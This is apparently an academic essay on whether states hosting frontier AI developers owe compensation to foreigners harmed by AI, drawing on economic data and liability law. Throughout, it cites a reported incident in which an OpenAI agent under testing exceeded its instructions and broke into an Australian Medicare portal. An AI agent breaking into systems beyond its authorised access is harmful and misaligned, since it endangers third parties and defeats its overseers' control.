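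*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) uses the Federal Reserve staff's forecasting model to estimate how much the data-centre boom has raised US GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP, and Furman assumed that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports. In the model, the extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as housing. GDP is still about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom, or roughly $100 billion a year and $300 per resident. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6%.

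The displaced activity is visible in the data, though its cause is less clear. Furman notes that private investment outside data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and that factory construction fell 22% in a year. Knightley, however, links some of the decline in technology building to the end of a federal programme that subsidised chip factories, so AI did not cause all of it.

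Furman says his result comes from one model and is not definitive. It also leaves out any increase in American workers' productivity from using AI, which would be the lasting gain. Furman thinks a small increase has begun, but the evidence is debatable, and Soto and colleagues found that productivity trends in the industries most exposed to AI had not clearly diverged from those in other industries. So far the measurable gain is mostly a spending boom, and Furman estimates that a reversal would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the following year.

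### Who receives the growth

Electricians and engineers receive some of the economic gain as wages, and shareholders receive much more. Knightley notes that the top 20% of American households by income hold 72% of the country's wealth and the bottom 60% hold 15%. He estimates that higher share prices have added about $144 billion a year to consumer spending, but his estimate treats AI as the cause of the entire $33 trillion rise in household financial assets since the release of ChatGPT. Furman finds that seven AI-related companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies over the period. Applying that share to Knightley's estimate would reduce the extra spending to about $60 billion a year.

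Foreigners own a little under a fifth of American shares, and they profit from Nvidia's rise just as American shareholders do. The boom may increase their portion. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) associates technology shocks of this kind with a lasting deterioration in the current account, the balance of what a country earns from and pays to the rest of the world. A country with a larger deficit has to borrow more abroad or sell more assets to foreigners, who then receive part of its later income.

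It seems right to count residents' gains from the AI industry as gains to the state, though this depends on what one takes a state to be. A government acts on behalf of its residents and can tax their gains, and governments themselves cite growth as a reason to welcome the industry. A lawyer may still say that the United States and a shareholder in Florida are different persons, and that the shareholder's profit is her own.

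Basing compensation on economic growth creates a problem of fairness inside the host state, because the people who would pay are not always the people who gained. If the US government paid foreign populations $10 billion out of general taxation, a cleaner in Ohio who owns no shares would contribute, although the AI boom's only effect on her may have been a higher electricity bill. Congress could avoid this by raising the money from AI companies or their shareholders, so the objection is more about how a state should fund compensation than whether it owes any.

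A more serious problem is that residents of other countries also gain. Australian pension funds, for example, own shares in Microsoft and Nvidia. If residents' gains count as gains to their state, Australia has also benefited from the industry whose agent broke into its Medicare portal.

### Countries that gain without hosting a developer

The imported equipment that lowers the data-centre boom's net contribution to American output is sold by foreign suppliers. In Furman's simulation, the extra imports come to about 1% of American GDP, or roughly $330 billion a year, more than three times what the boom added to American output. Foreign suppliers gain less than this, because they have costs and part of the price goes to Nvidia in California. Still, the boom has quite possibly raised output more abroad than in the United States.

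South Korea is the clearest case of a country that benefits from AI although none of its companies is a leading frontier developer. Samsung and SK Hynix make roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and an even larger share of the high-bandwidth kind that AI chips need, according to Soto and colleagues. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and its economy grew by more than 7% in 2025, largely on exports of AI hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Federal Reserve economists De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) also say the AI boom is increasing trade in data centre components.

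If economic gain alone created the debt, Taiwan, as a chip supplier, would owe foreign populations a good deal, perhaps more than the United States relative to the size of its economy. A defender of the argument could accept that Taiwan and South Korea owe compensation. More likely, she will say that a chip supplier is too far from the harm, because Taiwan has no say in how OpenAI tests its models. That reply is sensible, but it again relies on control rather than benefit. It is also incomplete, because supplier states have some control too. The Dutch government, for example, decides which countries may buy ASML's best machines.

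Some countries are in the opposite position, hosting data centres but receiving little of the income. In its February 2026 budget, India offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on income from serving foreign customers through Indian data centres. India still taxes the local company that runs the site, and if that company belongs to the same group, the tax authorities will accept a profit of 15% on its costs. Suppose running the site costs $1 billion a year and the cloud company earns $3 billion from the foreign customers. India would tax a profit of $150 million at about 25%, collecting some $38 million, and would collect nothing on the $3 billion. The data centres will also bring construction work and some salaries but, like American ones, few lasting jobs.

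Such a concession may not even bring in much investment. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre, which would be worth about $10 billion over its life in the United States. Losing the usual state tax incentives would cost its owner $338 million, and opening a year late $543 million. They advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections and not to spend public money on a lucrative industry. They estimate that India would move from fifth to second among the ten countries they compared if it built a year faster.

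If states owe compensation because they benefit, India would therefore owe much less than South Korea, and its share would be very small, even if the agent were running on a server in Mumbai when it caused harm and had never run in South Korea.

### What strategic advantage consists of

Strategic advantage matches the list of host states much better. One part of it is computing power. Phillips-Robins and his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, report that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing was in the United States in May 2025. The European Union had less than 5%, and Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI cluster in operation. Location matters because a government can regulate and inspect data centers on its territory, and could probably commandeer them in a war.

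Host states also benefit from military and intelligence uses of AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An intelligence agency would want an agent that can get into a government server on its own, as OpenAI's did in June 2026, but the same ability endangers foreigners.

The American government can also decide who gets chips. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that capped exports of AI chips to most countries. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, but Janet Egan, a former official in Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, thinks the episode showed other countries that Washington was willing and able to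 control their access. The same month, the administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year as part of a deal for a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

Egan expects the country that leads in supplying computing power to also have great influence over the rules for its use. This is the least certain part. The European Union has very little of the computing power, yet it wrote the first comprehensive AI law, and American companies have to follow that law when they sell there.

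The American and Chinese governments openly seek to lead in AI. An executive order of January 2025 made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". Two months later President Trump asked his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, how the United States could remain the "unrivaled world leader" in AI and other critical technologies. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to build a first-mover advantage and make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. After such statements, a government can hardly call the advantage an accidental by-product of private business. But the statements don't prove that either country has an advantage, and nobody has credibly estimated its monetary value. Egan and the Carnegie researchers also argue for American or allied leadership, which gives them a reason to stress how much it is worth.

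### When one country's gain is another's loss

Growth can leave everyone better off. If Taiwan's economy grows by 7%, Japan does not become poorer and may sell Taiwan more machinery. Strategic advantage is different because much of it consists of being ahead of others. Washington has power over Malaysia's access to chips only because Malaysia needs them and cannot easily buy equivalents elsewhere. If every country could make its own, that power would disappear, even though Americans would have as many chips as before. The Carnegie paper explicitly argues that democracies need "a shift in relative progress" rather than faster building worldwide.

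However, this advantage only partly comes at other states' expense. If AI helps the Pentagon fix weaknesses in its own networks, only those who want to break into them are worse off.

There is some evidence that other governments see the US lead in AI as a loss. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) describes how nine governments, including those of Britain, India, Japan and Canada, are building or buying their own AI resources. One motive is wariness of leaving AI to large foreign companies, but they also have others, such as supporting research that the market neglects, so only part of their spending is a cost of depending on the United States.

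Strategic advantage strengthens the case for compensation. A host state can claim that its economic growth left foreigners no worse off, but it cannot claim this about its power over their chip supply. It also cannot claim that the benefit of this power went to shareholders, because the state itself can refuse export licences.

But not every loss calls for payment. A baker who opens a better shop takes customers from the old one and owes it nothing. Countries have always gained ground on each other by building better universities or navies, and most people do not think the overtaken country has a claim. Foreign populations have a stronger claim if the host state got ahead by exposing them to danger. For example, if OpenAI's internal tests helped keep the United States ahead, they did so while exposing Australia to some of the risk.

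Compensation claims can also easily count the same thing twice. Suppose Chile spends $500 million on its own data centre purely to avoid depending on American licences. That sum is a fair measure of what the dependence costs Chile and a rough measure of what the leverage is worth to the United States. Claiming $500 million for the American gain and another $500 million for Chile's loss would therefore count the same dependence twice. Similarly, if Chile wants independence partly because it fears AI-driven cyberattacks, a separate payment for exposure to those attacks would partly duplicate the payment for dependence.

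### The protection that allies receive

Australia has a reason to be glad of the American lead. It depends on the United States for its defence, and if AI helps to deter China, Australia is safer too. Phillips-Robins and his colleagues add that a race led by authoritarian governments would carry a greater risk of catastrophic accidents, because such governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures. Many Australians would probably prefer an American lead with an occasional breach to a Chinese lead. For them, America's strategic gain is not a loss at all. (Whether China would really lead if the United States held back is a separate dispute.)

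This is the best reply to the argument from strategic advantage, and it may well be enough for close allies. But the United States sets the terms on which it shares the benefit. Egan recommends keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies while offering other partners computing power below that level. The Biden administration's caps on AI chip exports exempted 18 allies and partners, including Australia, Britain and Japan, but not Poland or Portugal, which are NATO members.

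American protection against China also doesn't protect allies from American software. OpenAI's agent got into an Australian government server even though Australia is a US ally. An ally can fairly weigh that risk against the protection and conclude that it still benefits overall. Nigeria can't, because it has no defence treaty with the United States. If a criminal uses an American model to attack the hospital in Lagos, its patients bear the risk without getting American protection in return.

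## The principle that those who profit from a risk should bear its costs

A patient at the hospital in Lagos could argue that Americans gain from frontier AI while she bears some of the risk, and that people who gain from a risk should also bear the losses. Unlike someone with a claim against people who benefited from a wrong, she does not have to show that anyone did wrong. She could make her claim even if the developer had been careful and the US government had supervised it well.

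The legal doctrine of *enterprise liability* applies a version of this principle to companies. Whoever runs and profits from a risky activity bears the losses typical of it, even without fault. A host state gains from frontier AI but usually does not run it, so whether the principle applies to such a state depends largely on whether profit alone is enough.

### Profiting from a risk and creating one

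In nineteenth-century France, a worker injured by a machine usually had to prove that the employer was at fault to be compensated. If a boiler burst and nobody could find out why, the worker got nothing. In 1897 the jurists Raymond Saleilles and Louis Josserand each published work arguing that the owner should pay anyway, because he had kept the boiler's earnings while it worked. Parliament reached a similar result in April 1898 by making industrial employers pay injured workers fixed sums regardless of fault.

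Other French lawyers preferred the rival theory of created risk, under which whoever creates a risk should be liable for any harm it causes, whether or not they profit from the risk. Suppose an engineer launches a homemade rocket for fun and it falls through a neighbour's greenhouse. The neighbour has a weak claim under the profit theory, because the engineer made no money from the rocket, but the engineer would have to pay under the theory of created risk.

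The two theories give different answers for host states. The American government gains from OpenAI's work but did not build or run the agent that entered the Medicare portal, so it could owe something under the profit theory and probably nothing under the theory that those who create a risk should bear its costs. The United Arab Emirates is in nearly the opposite position, because its research institute gives Falcon models away, which creates a risk that may never earn the state any money.

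"Profit" is also ambiguous. If it means money, the state's gain is modest. If it means any advantage, the engineer profited by having an afternoon's fun, and the two theories become almost the same. Strategic advantage counts as profit only in this broad sense, in which the nurse in Melbourne profits too.

Saleilles was writing about employers, who both ran their businesses and profited from them. He gave a reason for making whoever runs a dangerous business pay for its accidents. Charging someone who profits from a business that another person runs needs a separate argument.

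### Why a careful company should still pay

Keating's *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability* (2001) traces the modern principle to the workers' compensation laws that England and the United States adopted around the start of the twentieth century. He argues that, at its core, the principle holds that an activity should bear the cost of the accidents characteristic of it, and that the people who profit from the activity should share that cost. Under a fault rule, by contrast, victims bear the cost of accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented, even though the activity benefits others.

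Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, explains how a company can owe compensation for harm even if it was right to take the risk. An airline may reasonably fly, even though a plane will occasionally crash. But if one crashes onto a house, the airline acts unreasonably if it leaves the householder with the bill when it could spread the cost over everyone who gains from flying. Keating notes that the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick took a similar view of airport noise, thinking it fairest to place the cost on airports, airlines and, in the end, passengers.

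If OpenAI paid for its accidents and raised its prices by a few cents, the nurse in Melbourne would contribute through her subscription, and nobody would have to send her a bill. This way, every beneficiary can bear a share of the costs through prices without owing a separate debt to foreign populations. A host state might argue that it also bears a share already, since its tax revenue falls when a profitable developer pays damages.

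Keating's main example is *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), which the American government lost. A Coast Guard sailor named Lane came back drunk one night to his ship, which was under repair in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. For unknown reasons, he turned the wheels that controlled the drydock's tanks, flooding the dock. The ship slid off its blocks, and the ship and the dock both partly sank. The government argued that Lane had not been acting on its behalf. Judge Henry Friendly held it liable anyway, because damage by drunken sailors returning to their ship is a characteristic risk of running a ship. The government would have owed nothing if Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

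The case fits OpenAI's situation well, because nobody told the agent to break into the Medicare portal, just as nobody told Lane to flood the dock. In 1923 the law professor Young B. Smith similarly argued that employers should pay for accidents that happen when chauffeurs out on an errand take the car on a private trip, because such accidents are a predictable result of employing drivers. Developers now know that agents, too, sometimes go beyond their instructions. The portal's weak defences might not have excused OpenAI. Friendly ruled for Bushey even though most modern drydocks had automatic locks on their valves and he thought that making drydock owners bear the loss might have encouraged Bushey to fit them.

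### Risks that run one way

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, based liability without fault on the risks people impose on each other, not on who benefits. He argued that a victim may recover for an injury if the defendant exposed her to a risk greater in degree than, and different in kind from, any she imposed in return. He called such risks nonreciprocal. People in a house under a flight path do nothing to endanger the pilot, so the pilot must pay if the plane falls on them, even if he flew carefully. Two pilots in the same airspace impose roughly equal, or reciprocal, risks on each other, so one can recover from the other only by showing negligence.

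Fletcher was writing about private parties, but his test applies quite easily to countries. Nigeria has no frontier developer whose agents might break into American hospitals, so the risk is one-sided. The United States and China both have such developers, and each exposes the other to roughly the same danger. Under Fletcher's test, neither could claim from the other for ordinary accidents, but Nigerians could claim from both. The victim's right does not depend on whether the activity is useful, so Nigerians could still claim even though they also get cheap software.

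However, Fletcher's test supports the claim of the patient in Lagos and weakens the argument from benefit, because her claim would be just as strong if the American treasury lost money on AI. Her claim would also be against whoever created the risk, usually the developer. Fletcher treated the victim's right to compensation and the fairness of making a particular defendant pay as separate questions. He would excuse a defendant who could not have known of the danger, but developers can hardly claim ignorance now that several have disclosed intrusions of this kind.

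Keating thinks that Fletcher's test explains too little, because companies also have to pay for harm they cause without fault where the risks are not one-sided. He argues that fairness requires this when a large, organised activity can spread its losses over the people who benefit from it. His account therefore leaves more room than Fletcher's for a claim based on benefit.

### Applying the conditions to a host state

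These arguments make liability without fault plausible for a company when five conditions hold: it chose the activity, the loss is typical of what it does, it profits, it controls the risk, and it can spread the cost. The table applies these conditions to a developer, a state that hosts one, and a state that builds models itself.

| Condition | OpenAI | United States, as OpenAI's host | United Arab Emirates, as builder of Falcon |
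|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the activity | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Loss is typical of what it does | Yes | No | Yes |
| Profits | Mostly in prospect | Yes, in a broad sense | More in influence than in money |
| Controls the risk | Yes | In part | Yes, until it releases a model |
| Can spread the cost | Up to its assets and insurance | Yes, but not only among those who benefit | Yes, with the same difficulty |

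Under this principle, the benefit from a risk need not be financial. In *Mary M. v. City of Los Angeles* (1991), which Keating cites, California's Supreme Court made the city pay for an assault by a police officer on duty, partly because the community benefits substantially from the lawful use of police power, though the city made no money from policing. The case differs from that of frontier AI because Los Angeles employed the officer, while the United States does not employ OpenAI's engineers.

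A large country can spread a loss more easily than almost anyone. Ten billion dollars comes to about $75 for each American household, while a much smaller loss could close the hospital in Lagos. But Friendly said being better able to pay is not enough to create a duty. Keating's version also requires the cost to fall on people who benefit, and he objects to spreading it across unrelated activities. General taxation would spread it to people like the cleaner in Ohio, whose work is unrelated to AI, so his condition is fully met only if the money comes from AI companies and their investors.

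The American government partly chose frontier AI development, since it decided to pursue dominance in AI and supports the industry's growth. But it did not decide that OpenAI should exist, and allowing a company to operate is not much of a choice in a country where people may start a business without permission.

A host state also has only partial control over the risk. Congress could require developers to test agents on networks with no internet connection, but no official decides how a particular test is run. Rabin's *Some Thoughts on the Ideology of Enterprise Liability* describes two standard reasons for making an enterprise pay, which are that it can usually spread the loss better than the victim and that it can respond better to the incentive to be safe. A host state could respond to that incentive better than a foreign hospital could, but not as well as the developer.

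The argument fails the typicality condition because break-ins by agents are typical of training agents, not of governing a country. In the *Bushey* case, the government owned the ship and employed the sailor. A defender of the argument could describe the state's activity as "promoting frontier AI" and say that break-ins are typical of that. This description is fairly natural for a government with a national AI plan, but the same method would make states liable for too much. A government that promotes its football league, for example, would have to pay for every brawl its fans start abroad.

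The principle that holds for companies applies almost fully to a state that builds models, but only partly to a state that hosts a private developer. The American government gains and can afford to pay, but of the principle's conditions, those two depend least on what it did.

### When the public gains and a few people lose

Courts have also made governments pay compensation even when they were not at fault, on the ground that the public should share the loss when a government acts for everyone's benefit and a few people suffer unusual harm as a result. This reasoning does not depend on the government running a business.

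A leading French case is *Regnault-Desroziers* (1919), decided by the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court. From 1915 the army kept a large stock of grenades in a fort close to a built-up area, and soldiers handled them constantly to supply the front. The fort exploded on 4 March 1916. The court held that the state had to compensate an industrialist for losses, even if the army was not at fault, because the danger went beyond the normal risks between neighbours.

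Maurice Hauriou, a prominent scholar of administrative law, disliked the reasoning. Corneille, the member of the court who gave an independent opinion on the case, had found enough carelessness to decide it on fault. Hauriou warned in *Conditions et limites de la responsabilité pour risque* that the state would now have to pay even when criminals blew up a depot. The same worry arises when a criminal uses an American model to attack a hospital.

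Hauriou also argued that liability for risk is really insurance, and that nobody has a duty to insure others unless they agreed to it or a statute requires it. He thought judges should not invent such a duty, but he was happy for a legislature to create one if the risk was exceptional, the victims deserved special protection (for example, because they could not afford to prove fault), and the enterprise could absorb the cost.

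AI fits these conditions fairly well. A hospital in Lagos has little chance of proving what happened inside an unreleased model in California. But no legislature has authority over both the United States and Nigeria, so on Hauriou's view the duty would have to come from a treaty or an American statute. This is a serious objection to claiming that the duty already exists in law, though it leaves open whether governments should create one.

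Liability without fault could let a host state compensate foreigners without admitting that it had supervised a developer badly. *Fait générateur* (2020), part of a treatise on French administrative law, describes a similar situation, in which the old maxim that the sovereign can do no wrong stopped judges from finding the state at fault, but not from making it pay without fault.

The Conseil d'Etat's *Couitéas* (1923) rests more clearly on the sharing of public burdens. Couitéas claimed a large estate in Tunisia, then a French protectorate, and in 1908 a court ordered the removal of people who had settled there. The French government refused to send troops because it feared serious unrest and would have needed a military expedition against several thousand people. The Conseil d'Etat accepted the refusal but held that beyond a certain duration the loss was no longer an ordinary burden for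 him, and that the community had to bear it.

The United States Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). A shipbuilder working for the Navy defaulted, and the government took over the unfinished boats. Unpaid suppliers had legal claims on the boats, but those claims became worthless because they could not be enforced against government property. The court held that the government owed the suppliers compensation, saying that some people alone should not have to carry burdens that "in all fairness and justice, should be borne by the public as a whole."

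*Couitéas* is the closest of these cases to AI. The army itself stored the grenades and the Navy took the boats, but Couitéas lost his land because the government did not stop private people, since doing so would have harmed the public too much. A government that declines to restrain its AI developers because it wants growth or a lead over China is doing something similar. However, a court had already ordered the settlers' removal, so the money replaced help to which Couitéas had a right, whereas no court has ordered Washington to restrain OpenAI.

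### Whether foreigners can claim

All of these claimants had some legal tie to the government that paid them. The French principle, equality before public burdens, is usually traced to the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which says that all citizens should share the cost of public administration according to their means. Foreign populations are not citizens of the host state and do not share its costs.

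Courts have heard such claims from foreigners. In 1931 the US Supreme Court allowed a Russian shipping company to seek compensation after the American government took over its contracts for ships under construction in the United States. In 2011 the Conseil d'Etat made France compensate a foreign domestic worker who could not collect her wages because her employer was a diplomat with immunity. But both claimants had a connection to the country they sued, since the company's contracts were in the United States and the worker lived in France. In 2008 an American appeals court rejected a claim by a woman in Uzbekistan because she had no substantial connection with the United States. She said that local authorities had demolished her cafeteria at the request of the neighbouring American embassy, to improve the embassy's security.

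Morally, though, her claim looks stronger than an American's would have been. An American who loses a building for the sake of an embassy at least belongs to the public that the embassy serves, whereas she got nothing from it. Or suppose that the French fort had stood on the Swiss border and the explosion had destroyed houses on both sides. Unlike the French householders, the Swiss would have lost their homes to another country's war effort.

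The reason for ignoring small losses is also weaker for foreigners. Governments do not compensate people for every inconvenience, because a resident who suffers from a new road will later benefit from an airport that inconveniences someone else. These burdens roughly even out over a lifetime, but a patient in Lagos takes no part in that exchange with Americans. If anything, she should be able to claim for smaller losses than an American could.

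The best case against her is that equality needs a group whose members are supposed to be equal. French residents pay into the same budget and live under the same laws, so it makes sense to ask whether one of them has carried more than a fair share. *Distributive and Corrective Justice* (Keating, 2000) treats accident law as largely a matter of distributive justice, the fair sharing of burdens and benefits. Some philosophers think duties of this kind exist only within a state. Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that full standards of economic justice apply only among people under a common government, and that we owe outsiders more basic things, such as not harming them.

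This objection defeats the appeal to equality, since the United States does not have to give Nigerians the same share of its burdens and benefits as Americans. But the Swiss householders can object to losing their homes for France's gain without claiming equality with the French, and the duty they appeal to is close to the basic one that Nagel accepts. Their complaint depends on France having put them in danger, so extending it to AI again requires showing that a state puts foreigners in danger by hosting a private developer.

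### Making the state pay after the developer

One objection is that OpenAI should pay for the harm it causes. It ran the agent, hopes to profit from it, and can buy insurance. If the American government also has to pay, it arguably pays twice, because damages are generally tax-deductible. A profitable developer that pays $1 billion in damages can generally save $210 million in federal tax, so the treasury already bears about a fifth of the cost.

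The usual answer is *residual liability*, under which the state pays only what the developer and its insurer do not. Suppose an agent causes $10 billion of damage abroad, and the developer and its insurer together can pay $4 billion. The host state would owe at most $6 billion. For the Medicare portal it would owe nothing, because OpenAI could cover the loss. This prevents double payment, but the host state would rarely pay anything.

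There is a good reason for the host state, rather than the victim, to bear the costs a developer cannot pay. Company law limits shareholders' losses to what they invested, and that law comes from the host state or, in the United States, mostly from its individual states. Someone who sold a developer's shares at a large profit keeps the money even if foreign claims later bankrupt the company. A country that grants this protection and gains from the investment it attracts has helped create the shortfall. The argument does not depend on the state having controlled the agent.

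Nuclear power already has an arrangement of this kind. *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability* describes some schemes that back nuclear operators with state funds and protect them from unlimited claims, which might make the industry unviable. More generally, many governments have opposed strict liability for lawful activities on their territory, and the law has moved towards making operators pay, backed by insurance and compensation funds.

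But a state guarantee can make accidents more likely, because a developer that expects the government to pay everything above $4 billion has less reason to avoid a $10 billion accident. The government could charge developers for the guarantee, as it charges banks for deposit insurance, which would also spare the cleaner in Ohio the cost. Hauriou, who saw risk schemes as a form of insurance, thought that whoever pays the victim should be able to recover the money from the party at fault. A host state could compensate the hospital quickly and then pursue a careless developer, which would be far easier for the state than for the hospital.

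Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether public money should support private technological risk in fields that, unlike vaccination, do not clearly produce public goods. The benefit argument is useful here because a government that calls AI leadership a national goal has said that the public gains. If the government instead calls AI an ordinary private business, it has less reason either to guarantee developers' liabilities or to exempt them from paying in full.

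### Cars, medicines and other risky exports

The other objection is that nearly every country exports something dangerous. Japan taxes Toyota, whose cars kill people in Kenya, and India earns money from medicines that have side effects in Brazil. If a country owes compensation whenever it gains from a risk abroad, every trading country owes money to most others, and the claim against AI's host states is a small part of the total.

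A defender could limit the principle to large risks. Keating reports that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi justified ignoring minor nuisances partly because lawsuits over them would cost more than they achieved, and that he thought driving would need a similar limit if the law ever classed it as extra-hazardous. To cover AI but not cars, the limit would have to apply to the worst loss that one event could plausibly cause. Total harm would not separate them, because road accidents kill more than a million people a year, while the Medicare breach did little proven damage. Car crashes are small and frequent, so ordinary insurance can handle them, but a single attack by AI agents might shut down hospitals in several countries. The Medicare breach, however, would fall below this limit.

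Consent distinguishes the cases better. Kenya decides which cars to admit and how fast they may go, and a Brazilian patient takes a medicine in the hope of getting better. Australia had no such choice, because even if it had banned ChatGPT, OpenAI's agent could have reached the Medicare portal from a computer in the United States. Consent to ordinary exports is sometimes poorly informed as well. In 2022 the World Health Organization linked the deaths of dozens of children in The Gambia to contaminated cough syrups made in India. The Gambia had admitted the syrups without being able to test them properly. But the product was defective and supervision was probably poor, so the families could base a claim on fault.

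Fletcher's reciprocity principle excuses some trade in risky products, such as the cars Germany and Japan sell each other, but not Japan's car exports to Kenya, which exports no cars to Japan. For poor countries that mainly import risky products, the case against compensation rests almost entirely on consent.

The conditions of size and consent together exclude ordinary cars and medicines from the principle, but they do not limit it to AI. Smoke from a power station crosses a border without anyone's permission, and so do guns that smugglers buy in Texas and carry into Mexico. Mexico sued American gunmakers over those guns and lost in the US Supreme Court in 2025, but it did not seek compensation from the American government. A defender of the principle should probably accept that the United States may owe Mexico compensation for the guns. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt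 that states hosting AI developers owe compensation.

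## The principle that those who benefit from a wrong should help repair it

Enterprise liability fits a host state badly, because a host state usually does not run the risky business. The *beneficiary-pays principle* avoids this problem because it holds that someone who gains from a wrong may owe its victims something, even if she did not commit the wrong, cause it or ask for the gain. If a developer wronged the patient in Lagos and could not pay her, she might seek compensation from the United States without proving that any American official had been careless. But she would have to show that somebody did wrong, which enterprise liability does not require.

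The principle came out of arguments about past injustice. In 1973 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended preferential hiring of women and Black Americans. She accepted that it disadvantaged young white men, few of whom had wronged anyone, but thought this not entirely inappropriate, because they had benefited from wrongs their community had done. Other philosophers have since applied the idea to colonialism and greenhouse gas emissions. They were not writing about AI, so applying their arguments to it involves some guesswork.

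### Four farmers on an island

The political theorist Daniel Butt defends the principle in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), where he imagines four farmers who live apart from one another on an island where only one crop grows. Each needs 200 kilos a year to survive. A works from dawn to dusk and harvests 700 kilos, while B, C and D work five hours a day and harvest 200 each. D, who wants to work less, secretly diverts an underground river towards her own land but gets the engineering wrong. Her crop and C's both fail, and B, who knew nothing about the diversion, harvests 400 kilos. D kills herself in despair. C will starve unless A or B gives her 200 kilos.

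If the person best able to help should do so, C should go to A, who has 500 kilos to spare. Butt finds that conclusion hard to accept. B's extra 200 kilos came from the same act that ruined C, and B could hand them over and still have as much as in a normal year. Neither A nor B caused the loss or was at fault, so B's gain seems to be the reason to ask her rather than A. But A also worked much harder than B, which complicates the comparison. Some readers may want to protect what A earned rather than take back what B gained by luck.

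Butt extends this conclusion to victims who are worse off but not destitute. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A wrongdoer harms a victim, and the same act benefits a third person.
2. Anyone who condemns the act because of the harm it did should want that harm undone, as long as undoing it does not make her a victim too.
3. The third person can undo some of the harm by giving up her gain.
4. If she refuses because she would like to keep the gain, she undermines her own condemnation.
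5. So if the wrongdoer cannot or will not repair the harm, she has a duty to help repair it.

The duty covers only gains and losses that follow automatically from the wrong, and it never requires the beneficiary to end up worse off than if the wrong had not happened.

Step 2 is the doubtful one. B could sincerely condemn what D did and still think that only D had a duty to repair it, or that with D gone everyone should share the loss. Butt, in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* (2014), tries to show that this position is inconsistent. He imagines a woman telling a child that she is sorry a bully threw his ball over her fence and that it is wrong he does not have it, but that he cannot have it back. The example is persuasive, but perhaps only because the ball belongs to the child. The American treasury's gains from AI never belonged to anyone in Lagos. Butt concedes that this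 kind of reasoning may explain why some people accept the principle but not give anyone else a reason to accept it.

### Benefits that nobody asked for

Critics object that a person should not owe a debt merely because something good happened to her. David Hume went to court when a contractor billed him for house repairs he had not agreed to. He argued that if he had to pay, tradesmen could go around Edinburgh repairing whatever they liked and charging the owners. The philosopher Robert Fullinwider's example includes a wrongdoer. Your neighbour pays builders to resurface his driveway, but an enemy of his swaps the instructions so that they resurface yours while you are on holiday. Fullinwider thinks paying your neighbour would be generous but is not your duty.

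Butt replies that the example seems strong because it suggests you must pay the full cost or nothing. If the neighbour paid £500 and the new surface is worth only £200 to you, you can give him £200 and be no worse off. Butt later gave a version in which the case for paying is stronger. A gardener cuts your hedge into a peacock, at a cost of £1,000 to your neighbour. You had already written to the same gardener to order a peacock but forgot to post the letter, so you are delighted. Your neighbour knocks, and you open the door holding an envelope of cash. He explains what happened and asks for the envelope. Butt reports that audiences still divide sharply over whether you must hand it over.

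To those who doubt that this duty exists, he offers the weaker claim that you would deserve blame for keeping the money, whether or not anyone may force you to pay. The weaker claim is nearly as useful against a host state, because other countries can rarely force the United States to pay anyway.

Host states cannot easily object that they did not ask for the benefit, because the American and Chinese governments have declared that they want to lead in AI. Fullinwider himself allowed that someone who knowingly and voluntarily benefits from a wrong may be less than innocent, and that it may be fitting for her to bear some of the cost.

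The political theorist Avia Pasternak argues that someone who voluntarily benefits from injustice can owe more than she gained. Unterreiner, in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, summarises her example of a company that knowingly buys from a foreign factory whose bosses violate their workers' rights. If the factory cannot pay the workers, Pasternak thinks it reasonable to make the company pay them more than it made from the deal. Unterreiner finds her reasoning too broad, because it would also cover a newspaper that attracts subscribers by opposing an unjust president, and few people would fine that newspaper. He would condemn only someone who chooses to take the benefit and mainly intends to use the injustice for her own gain.

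The American government wants an AI industry but does not want AI agents to break into Australian websites. Under Unterreiner's test, it would probably owe nothing unless it rejected a safety rule to help the industry grow faster. *Intention, benefits, and benefitting from injustice*, an article in the South African Journal of Philosophy, also sorts beneficiaries by their psychology. Such tests are hard to apply to governments because the officials who support an industry want different things from it.

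Pasternak's view is more promising for foreign populations because host states know about the risks. But the claim then no longer rests on benefit alone, because a government that knowingly profits from a wrong is not an innocent beneficiary. It owes part of its debt for having gone along with the wrong.

### The gain has to come from the wrong

The principle covers gains from a wrong, but a host state's gains come mostly from an industry in which wrongs sometimes happen. The United States gained almost nothing from OpenAI's agent getting into the Medicare portal. If OpenAI had run the agent on a network with no internet connection, the company would probably have ended up with nearly the same model and the government with nearly the same tax revenue.

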